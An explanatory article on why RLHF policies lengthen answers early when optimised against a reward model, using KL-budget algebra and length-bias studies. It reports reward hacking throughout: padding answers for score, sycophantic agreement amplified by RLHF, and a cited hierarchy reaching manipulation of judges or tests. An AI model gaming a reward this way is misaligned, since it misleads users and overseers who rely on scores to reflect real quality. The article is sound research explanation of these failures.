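# Why verbosity comes early when a policy is optimised against a reward model

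## What does it mean to say that verbosity is the first direction a policy finds?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they choose. Training then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

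RLHF also tends to make answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. After training, the mean answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human ratings. It rose from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of dialogues with synthetic preferences. Headings, bullets and bold type often accompany the extra length, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the combination "chattiness".

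A stronger claim is that length comes *first*, before training has improved anything harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), arranges the ways of gaming a reward in a hierarchy in which models first amplify surface features such as verbosity, then fabricate plausible reasoning, and eventually manipulate the judge or the test itself. That ordering is plausible, but "first" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports the claim in one sense may have no bearing on it in another.

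### From preference pairs to a trained policy

RLHF begins with a model that has learned to continue text from the web, so the model may well follow a question with more questions. Developers fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers to teach it to respond. A *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

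Next come the preferences. The model writes two answers to one prompt and a person marks the better one (upvotes or another AI model can stand in for the person). A *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns from many such pairs. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

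$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. This formula has no term for length, but each answer gets a single score that covers its facts, tone, layout and everything else. If longer answers win more of the comparisons, the reward model can therefore learn to score them higher.

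The last step optimises the policy, written $\pi$, against the reward model's score, the *proxy reward*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises drift from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the new policy writes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of one nat means that the policy's answers are, in geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset each nat. At 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used in their standard runs, a change that adds one nat must raise the reward by more than 0.04 points to improve the objective.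 This is why practitioners say that training uses up a *KL budget*.

The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for quality. The quality itself is called the *gold reward*, and experimenters often represent it with a larger fixed reward model. If training raises the proxy score far enough, the gold reward stalls or falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

### Four ways to spend a KL budget

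The simplest method involves no training at all. *Best-of-n* draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. One can work out its KL exactly if no two answers tie. Rank every answer the reference policy might write from worst (0) to best (1). A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ draws lands there with density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the log of that ratio gives

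$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 8$, the KL divergence is $2.079 - 0.875$, or about 1.20 nats. It grows slowly with $n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses up to 60,000 draws per prompt, and the divergence reaches only about 10 nats. The ranking can use any score, so picking the longest of eight answers increases the divergence no more than picking the best of eight.

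The other three methods change the model itself.

- *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score better than a helper network predicted. A clipping rule cancels the update for tokens whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) makes a similar update without the helper network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and measures each one against the group's mean and standard deviation.
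- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward (*tilting*). DPO inverts that relation, treats $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as an implicit reward, and fits the policy straight to the preference pairs.

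Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. So a claim about how much KL it takes to increase length only makes sense within one method.

### What counts as a direction

A *direction* is a change in behaviour that can be made larger or smaller. Take a prompt that Lambert uses, a request for advice on sleeping better. A brief answer might run:

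> Keep a fixed bedtime, skip caffeine after lunch, and keep the bedroom dark and quiet.

Here is the same advice at five times the length:

> Improving your sleep quality is a great goal, and there are several things you can do about it. First, it helps to keep a fixed bedtime, so that you go to bed at the same time every night. It is also a good idea to skip caffeine after lunch, since caffeine late in the day can make sleep harder. Finally, keep your bedroom dark and quiet, because a dark and quiet room is a better place to sleep.

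And here it is with a heading and bullets:

> **Better sleep: three habits**
> - Bedtime: keep it fixed
> - Caffeine: none after lunch
> - Bedroom: dark and quiet

The second answer is further along the length direction than the first, while the third is further along the formatting direction, with hardly any change in word count. Length and formatting usually change together in real models, but they are separate, and a reward model could favour either without the other. A policy "finds" a direction when training shifts probability towards answers that lie further along it.

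*Verbosity* means length beyond what the content needs, and it becomes an *exploit* when it raises the proxy reward without a matching rise in the gold reward. A longer answer is not necessarily verbose. The longer answer that Lambert prints for the sleep prompt adds morning light, dimmed lamps and what to do when lying awake, and a reader with insomnia may well want all of it. To test whether reward models favour verbosity, *One Bias After Another* (2026) has a language model rewrite a solution to be at least two to three times longer while keeping the same answer, which leaves the substance more or less unchanged.

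Separating verbosity from useful length is harder for a whole training run, though a comparison run can help. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. A variant that rescales rewards to discourage needless length kept answers at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain comparable to ordinary GRPO's or better. Nearly all of the length that ordinary GRPO added on that benchmark was therefore verbosity. This may not be true of every run, since Singhal and colleagues allow that length may reflect real informativeness.

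### Three meanings of "first"

In one sense, the first direction is the steepest, meaning the one that yields the most proxy reward for a small, fixed KL budget, such as a fraction of a nat. The budget has to be fixed because reward grows in proportion to a small step while KL grows with its square, so the ratio of reward to KL becomes enormous near zero for any direction that increases reward at all. Steepness is a property of the reward model and the reference policy, and one could in principle measure it without training anything.

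Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide the closest thing to direct evidence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with DPO on a summarisation task and regressed the implicit reward of each model's own outputs on output length. Length explained more of the variation when the KL budget was small, and more in small models than in large ones. This fits the idea that a policy uses its first nats of KL mostly to change length. However, the regression doesn't measure reward gained per nat, and they offer only as a hypothesis the general claim that limited capacity or budget leads a model to rely on simple features.

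"First" can mean earliest, so that verbosity is the property of the answers that changes before the others during training. This is what people usually mean when they look at a training log. Which property changes first depends on the optimiser as well as the reward, because a loss function can favour long answers whatever the reward model scores. Length can also seem to change first merely because it is easy to measure. Tokens can be counted exactly at every step, whereas a small gain in accuracy may take hundreds of graded answers to detect. The GRPO run in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* shows answer length rising throughout training, which is compatible with length coming first, but equally with everything improving at once.

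"First" can mean largest, in the sense of the direction that contributes most to the total reward gain. To measure how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and computed the average reward gain within each bucket, weighted by the number of answers in it. This *non-length reward gain* is the improvement between answers of similar length. It made up about 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is unreliable on its own because answers had lengthened so much that few buckets held both old and new ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was still only 15%.

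These meanings are easy to confuse. Length could be the steepest direction yet contribute little to the final gain, because answers run out of room to grow. The Stack Exchange answers started near the length limit, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is why other features supplied over half of the gain there. Length could also account for nearly all of the final gain in a run whose first steps fixed something else, such as answers that break off in the middle. Comparing the policy only before and after training would not show which change came first.

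The steepest direction need not be the earliest one either. An optimiser follows noisy estimates from sampled answers and need not take the route that uses the least KL. KL also builds up slowly at first. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in PPO training, so a tenth of the way through such a run the policy has used about a hundredth of its final KL. Someone who checks the model at ten evenly spaced points therefore sees almost nothing of the low-KL region in which steepness is defined.

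### The argument, and the condition it needs

There are three reasons to expect length and formatting to come early. First, they raise the proxy reward with only a small increase in KL. Second, adding a sentence or a row of bullets seldom turns a high score into a low one, whereas changing a factual claim or a line of reasoning can. Third, the reference policy already writes both longer and shorter answers to the same prompt. Training can only reinforce what the policy samples, so it can reinforce longer answers but not a correct proof that the model never produces. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model, the mean length rose from 100 tokens to 141 without any training.

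Wang and colleagues state the first part directly, calling verbosity a "low-cost pathway" to high proxy scores and surface features easier to generate than better reasoning. Long answers take more computation to write than short ones, so for the argument to work, "low-cost" has to refer to a small divergence from the reference policy or to how little the model must learn. Each part also bears mainly on a different meaning of "first". Low KL divergence supports "steepest", and ease of sampling supports "earliest". Neither supports "largest" unless the reward keeps rising as answers get longer.

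The argument holds only if the reward model tends to score longer answers to the same prompt higher. Some reward models favour shorter answers, at least on some tasks. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, counting how often each one scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. A model built on DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the verbose one and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it was the concise one. The other four did worse when the correct solution was verbose. One of them scored 81.2% with concise correct solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. These preferences may not carry over to open-ended chat. If they did, the argument would predict early lengthening in a policy trained against the DeBERTa model, and no lengthening, or even shorter answers, in policies trained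 against the other four.

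## Why does a reward model pay for length and formatting at all?

In preference data, the longer answer usually wins slightly more than half the time. In the data that Singhal and colleagues used, it won 55.7% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack Exchange and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models trained on these comparisons tracked length much more closely than the preferences did. Among eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length correlated at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD.

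### How a slight majority becomes a strong correlation

Take a simplified reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_k w_k \phi_k$. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each training step moves the weight $w_k$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\Delta r))\,\Delta\phi_k\big],$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the chosen answer minus the rejected one. If all scores start out equal, the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta r)$ is one half for every pair, and each weight moves with the average difference in its feature. Length differs in almost every pair, so even a slight majority adds up to a steady push in one direction. A feature such as "cites a source that doesn't exist" differs in few pairs, and a real reward model must first learn to recognise it.

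The loss also keeps the weight on length from growing without limit. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would do best on WebGPT by scoring the longer one $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or 0.23 points, higher, because that gap corresponds to a 55.7% chance of winning. The learned preference for length can therefore stay small in points.

The correlation can still be high because it measures how much of the reward's variation follows length relative to everything else that makes the reward vary. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so length accounts for about half of the variance in reward among eight answers to a WebGPT prompt. The same calculation gives 30% on Stack Exchange and 45% on RLCD. Accuracy, relevance, tone and noise account for the other half on WebGPT. The WebGPT reward model had evidently learned little about accuracy, relevance or tone, since it picked the preferred answer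 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than the always-longer rule.

An optimiser responds to whatever differences in reward exist between answers. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within a group of answers, so if those rewards vary mostly because of length, its update will strongly favour long answers, even when the extra length adds little reward.

### Easy pairs and balanced data

Singhal and colleagues tracked every training pair over several passes through the data to see how the reward models came to depend on length. After each pass except the first, they recorded the model's *confidence* on the pair, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, so the models never learned to distinguish the two answers in those pairs.

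They then grouped the pairs by average confidence and found that the share won by the longer answer rose steadily with confidence. The longer answer had usually won when the model was confident and right, while most of its confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher when the shorter one had won. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which length gives the right answer, disproportionately influences what the reward model learns.

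They also retrained the reward models on altered data. Each cell below shows accuracy on held-out pairs, then the correlation between reward and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
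| All pairs plus random pairings | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

The low-confidence row is evidence against the "easy pairs" explanation. If a few easy examples had taught the model to favour length, training without them should have removed most of the correlation, but on WebGPT and RLCD it barely changed.

Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap, in steps of ten tokens. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, along with nearly all of the reward model's accuracy. On Stack Exchange, the balanced model still predicted preferences fairly well, so it had learned to use something other than length, and a policy trained against it wrote shorter answers than the model it started from. On RLCD, the correlation barely fell, possibly because balancing evens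 out how often longer answers win but doesn't remove other features that go with length. RLCD's losing answers came from a model prompted to be unhelpful, and a reward model that learned to detect effort or detail would still score longer answers higher.

The results for random pairings are the most informative. Singhal and colleagues took an answer that had lost its comparison and labelled it better, for its own prompt, than a winning answer to a different prompt. This teaches the reward model that an answer should fit its question. Since winners tend to be longer, these extra pairs also label the longer answer as worse more often than not. The length correlation fell by a third to a half while accuracy held steady or rose slightly, so at least that much of the original correlation wasn't helping to predict preferences.

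### Length as a fair signal

The rest of the correlation may well be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right length depends on the question. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old needs a longer answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a sentence or two. On this view, a method that suppresses length for every question discards real information about quality.

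They tested this on WebGPT with reward models built on Vicuna-7B, sorting the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones. An ordinary reward model got 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral pairs wrong. Balancing the data changed these error rates to 44% and 37%, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. A model that estimates from the prompt how much length should count reached 63.2% accuracy, and its rewards had almost no overall correlation with length.

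That one-point gain over the ordinary model modestly supports the idea that reward models should adjust to the question. The sorting is also weaker evidence than the names suggest, because Bu and colleagues assigned pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by what each question needed. A pair can therefore count as length-sensitive because of which answer won, regardless of why the reader chose it.

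*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature *spurious* if the true quality of an answer no longer depends on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known. Preference labels record only which answer won. If detail and length always rise together, a reward for detail and a reward for length predict the same labels, and collecting more preference data of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

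Length also correlates with less obvious traits, such as whether a reply sides with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for model and prompt. A reward model that penalised this flattery would appear to favour long answers even if length itself had no effect on its scores.

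### Changing the length and keeping the content

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of content by rewriting an answer to change its length but not its meaning, then scoring it again. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They had GPT-4o-mini adjust one answer in each pair to match the length of the other, by adding or cutting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, paraphrasing and changing the format. A classifier then checked that the meaning was preserved. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the reward model's ranking. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, 47.43% of pairs were length-biased.

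This figure doesn't mean that length decides half of all comparisons, because Kim and colleagues selected pairs with a longer winner, where a length bias is most likely to show. Paraphrasing and reformatting might also reverse a close ranking without any change in length, and the flip count doesn't correct for that. Small reward models of this type are also weak judges in general. A related 3-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, with a score of 48.6%. When people had chosen a much shorter answer, the model agreed with them only 24.9% of the time. Retraining on the rewritten pairs raised that to 49.3%.

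The padded mathematics solutions in *One Bias After Another* are a cleaner test because correctness is a fixed standard. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the padded correct ones 477, so the first two groups are almost equal in length. The four reward models that did worse when the correct solutions were padded are newer than the DeBERTa model. Their developers trained them on data curated to discourage a preference for length, and *One Bias After Another* attributes the drop to overcorrection.

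Tests like these can rule out that the longer answer won because it contained more facts. They can't isolate length, because nobody can add 300 words to a solution without also adding repetition or explanation. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that an answer splits approximately into content and length, and that an editor can change one while preserving the other. The tests also don't establish that a reader would be indifferent to the added length. Some readers would welcome the extra steps in a padded solution, and others would reasonably mark it down, although it's hard to defend ranking a correct but padded solution below a wrong one.

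These rewrites also differ from a policy's own longer answers, which usually add some content along with the words. The scores on those answers determine which way training pushes the policy, and the rewriting test helps to show whether the push is towards an exploit or an improvement.

### How large the bias is in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* measured the same five reward models in several ways, and the results disagree even about the sign.

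| Reward model | Correlation across all answers in RewardBench 2 | Average correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | Change in accuracy when the correct solution is padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | +34.2 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | −25.0 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | −7.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −13.9 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −11.8 points |

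The correlation pooled across prompts, shown in the first column of figures, is the least useful. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, but it does change the pooled correlation. If prompts that need long answers also receive high scores, the correlation will be positive even if the reward model favours neither long nor short answers to the same prompt.

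This has misled researchers trying to fix the problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates the effect of length on reward and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the method left all four recent models with negative correlations within prompts, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. The method still appeared to work because the average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

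The within-prompt column comes closest to the conditions of optimisation. It uses 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts, and its correlations are far below the 2023 values of 0.55 to 0.72. If rewards and lengths roughly follow a bell curve, keeping the highest-scoring of eight answers increases average length by about 1.42 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations of length. This is about one standard deviation at a correlation of 0.72 and a fifth of one at 0.134. Better reward models probably explain only part of the decline. The DeBERTa model has the classic length bias, yet its correlation here is only 0.168, so the prompts and candidate answers must matter too.

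A length preference can also coexist with good benchmark results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) had reward models choose between short scenarios of about 14 words each, and every model tended to choose the longer one. Each extra token added 0.07 to 0.14 to the log-odds, so five extra tokens would turn an even choice into a 59% to 67% one. Because the two scenarios were nearly equal in length on average, correcting for length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03. (The slope can't carry over to long answers, where a hundred extra tokens would make the choice all but certain.)

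*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) has the best recent figures on formatting. It splits RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or less of a surface feature. FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap was similar for paragraph breaks (93.2% against 75.6%) and exclamation marks (90.8% against 71.1%). The paper also reports a gap for bold type, but when the better answer had less of it, every model scored exactly 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that there were only a handful of such pairs.

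A much larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, led RewardBench in December 2025, and its gap for length was only one point. On RM-Bench, which sets style against correctness, Shinoda and colleagues found that it scored 92.8% when the better answer was more stylish but 52.4%, close to chance, when the worse answer was. These splits vary style as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to length and how much to layout. RM-Bench pairs are also harder to tell apart, since the model scored 79.7% on the intermediate split, against 96.6% on RewardBench. It seems to choose correctly when one answer is plainly better and to rely on style when the difference is subtle, as it often is between answers sampled from the same policy.

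## How much divergence from the reference model does extra length cost?

Training against a reward model that slightly favours long answers pushes the policy to write longer ones. How much longer they can get within a small KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how closely reward tracks length among the reference policy's answers, and on how much those answers vary in length. Under different plausible assumptions about that variation, making answers 50% longer requires a divergence of between 0.1 and about 3 nats.

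### Length moves at the rate of its covariance with reward

Take one prompt and the tilted policy from the RLHF objective. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, so that $\lambda = 0$ leaves the reference policy unchanged:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big].$$

Let $g(y)$ be any feature of an answer that one can express as a number, such as its token count. Its mean under the tilted policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\lambda r}]/Z(\lambda)$, and differentiating that ratio gives

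$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g, r).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the covariance under the reference policy, so mean length starts to rise if the reference's longer answers to a prompt tend to score higher. If length and reward are uncorrelated under the reference policy, mean length doesn't change at first, however strongly reward depends on other features.

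Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded behaviour, although they focus on models that agree with a user's false belief. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so it corresponds to $\lambda$ here.) They also show that, for any strength of optimisation, the total change is exactly $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, e^{\lambda r})/Z(\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ grows, the exponential puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers. A few rare answers with very high scores can therefore cause a behaviour that declines under light optimisation to increase under heavy optimisation.

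If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of the reference model's answers, its initial rate is $p(1-p)$ times the gap in mean reward between answers with it and answers without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of the answers and 0.0196 for one that appears in 2% of them. With the same reward gap, the rarer behaviour therefore starts out almost 13 times more slowly.

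Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For each question containing a misconception, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection increased agreement as $n$ grew, and on the others it reduced agreement. This is good evidence that the sign predicts the direction, but they didn't test how fast the change happens, and they didn't study length.

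### From optimisation strength to nats

The tilted policy's divergence from the reference is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] - \log Z(\lambda)$. Its derivative simplifies to $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$, so for small $\lambda$ the divergence is about $\lambda^2\sigma_r^2/2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference policy. A budget of $K$ nats therefore allows $\lambda \approx \sqrt{2K}/\sigma_r$. Multiplying by the covariance, which equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, gives

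$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g] \;\approx\; \rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2K}.$$

The spread of the reward cancels out, so for a given budget, a reward model whose scores differ by hundredths of a point lengthens answers as much as one whose scores differ by whole points, provided the correlation between reward and length is the same. Suppose that correlation is 0.72, the standard deviation of length is 30 tokens and the budget is 0.02 nats. The square root of twice the budget is 0.2, so mean length rises by $0.72 \times 30 \times 0.2$, or about four tokens. Doubling that rise takes four times the budget.

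The same algebra gives the steepness of a direction, meaning the proxy reward it yields for a small fixed divergence $K$ from the reference model. A policy that tilts on length alone gains about $\rho\,\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$ in reward, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and reward, compared with $\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$ for a policy that tilts on the reward itself. With a correlation of 0.72, lengthening answers indiscriminately gains 72% of the reward available at that divergence. With a correlation of 0.134, the highest that any of the newer reward models in the previous section showed within AlpacaEval prompts, it gains 13%.

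So the steepest feature is the one that correlates most strongly with reward among the reference's answers to the same prompt. A small change in any feature takes little divergence, so length has no special advantage there. On WebGPT, length accounted for 52% of the variance in reward. A feature uncorrelated with length could therefore account for at most the other 48%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69, so it could not be steeper than length. On Stack Exchange, length correlated with reward at 0.55, so a feature uncorrelated with length could have a correlation of up to 0.84 and be steeper.

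On either dataset, a feature that usually accompanies length, such as detail, could still raise reward more than length does for the same divergence. A policy that shifts towards longer answers also picks up whatever else the reference model tends to write in them. A high correlation between length and reward therefore means that extra length gains a lot of reward for little divergence, but not that it is an exploit.

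### The square-root ceiling

The approximation above holds for small budgets. For larger ones there is a ceiling on the reward gain, which follows from an identity that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses to prove that tilting is the best possible response to a KL penalty. For any policy $\pi$ and any function $f$ of the answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^f\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f),$$

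where $\pi_f \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^f$ is the reference tilted by $f$. The last divergence can't be negative, so the left side never exceeds $\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^f]$.

Now suppose the reward is *sub-Gaussian* under the reference policy, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve. Formally, $\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{t(r-\mu)}] \le t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$, where $\mu$ is the reference's mean reward. Putting $f = t(r - \mu)$ into the inequality and dividing by $t$ gives

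$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias use this argument for the gold reward in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), and show that the amount of preference data also limits its gain. Mroueh proves the bound for sub-Gaussian rewards in general in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), and points out that a better training algorithm can't beat it, because the bound depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy.

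Here $\sigma$ equals the standard deviation only for a bell curve and a few other distributions. For a skewed reward, $\sigma$ can be much larger than the standard deviation, so the gain can exceed the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2K}$.

Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root dependence back to work by Russo and Zou in 2016 on selection bias in data analysis. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the same pattern in RLHF training runs, where reward is roughly linear in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. It explains the pattern by the same small-step approximation, and takes the fit as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in the region of small changes. The sub-Gaussian bound weakens that inference, since a bell-shaped reward gives the same straight line at any distance from the reference.

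The proof also works with length in place of reward. If the reference's answer lengths are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma_L$, a policy that raises the mean length by $\Delta$ tokens must diverge from the reference by at least $\Delta^2/(2\sigma_L^2)$ nats.

### Best of eight in standard deviations and tokens

In the earlier bell-curve model of best-of-8, with the 0.72 correlation from WebGPT, length rises by 1.02 standard deviations and reward by 1.42. The divergence is 1.20 nats. The largest possible reward gain at that divergence is 1.55 standard deviations, so best-of-8 achieves about 92% of the maximum.

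We can convert this to tokens using an earlier measurement. The longest of eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 100 for a single answer. If the lengths follow a bell curve, this 41-token difference is 1.42 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 29 tokens. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers should then add about 30 tokens.

PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 230. On the same bell curve, that is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations, which requires a divergence of at least about 10 nats. The first ten extra tokens would account for 0.06 nats of this and the last ten for 1.5. So the full growth in length over a run may require a large divergence even where the first few tokens add little. The 10-nat estimate depends heavily on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail, where eight samples per prompt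 provide very little evidence.

### Illustration: a constant chance of stopping

An answer ends when the policy emits a special end token. Suppose the reference has a 1% chance of doing so at every position, which gives a mean length of 100 tokens. Suppose also that the new policy chooses the same words with the same probabilities and differs only in its chance $q$ of stopping. The divergence is then the cost of the changed stopping decision at one position, multiplied by the expected number of positions:

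$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{q}\left[q\log\frac{q}{0.01} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.99}\right].$$

Reaching a mean of 150 tokens requires a stopping probability of $q = 1/150$, so the chance of continuing at each position rises from 99% to 99.33%. Each decision adds 0.00064 nats of divergence, and 150 of them add 0.095. Doubling the mean length from 100 to 200 tokens adds 0.31 nats.

Formatting can also change with little divergence, for a similar reason. If the reference model opens a bulleted list in 30% of its answers, a policy that does so in 60% diverges from it by at least 0.19 nats. The later bullets add almost nothing, provided both models continue a list in the same way.

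### Illustration: a fact the reference rarely gets right

Now take a prompt that the reference answers correctly 2% of the time. The cheapest way to raise that to 90% is to make all the correct answers more likely by the same factor and all the wrong ones less likely, which costs

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.02} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

on that prompt. This is about 34 times the cost of adding 50 tokens in the stopping example. With only 0.095 nats to use, a policy could lengthen its answers by half, or it could raise its accuracy on this prompt from 2% to about 11%.

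The divergence is high because the reference rarely gets the fact right, not because the fact is a matter of substance. If the reference is already right half the time, reaching 90% takes only 0.37 nats, and reaching 71% takes 0.095. Content also requires little divergence when the reference produces it often.

Exploits at the other extreme almost never appear in the reference model's output. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. The best sequence they found had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under Llama 2 chat. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 chat by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

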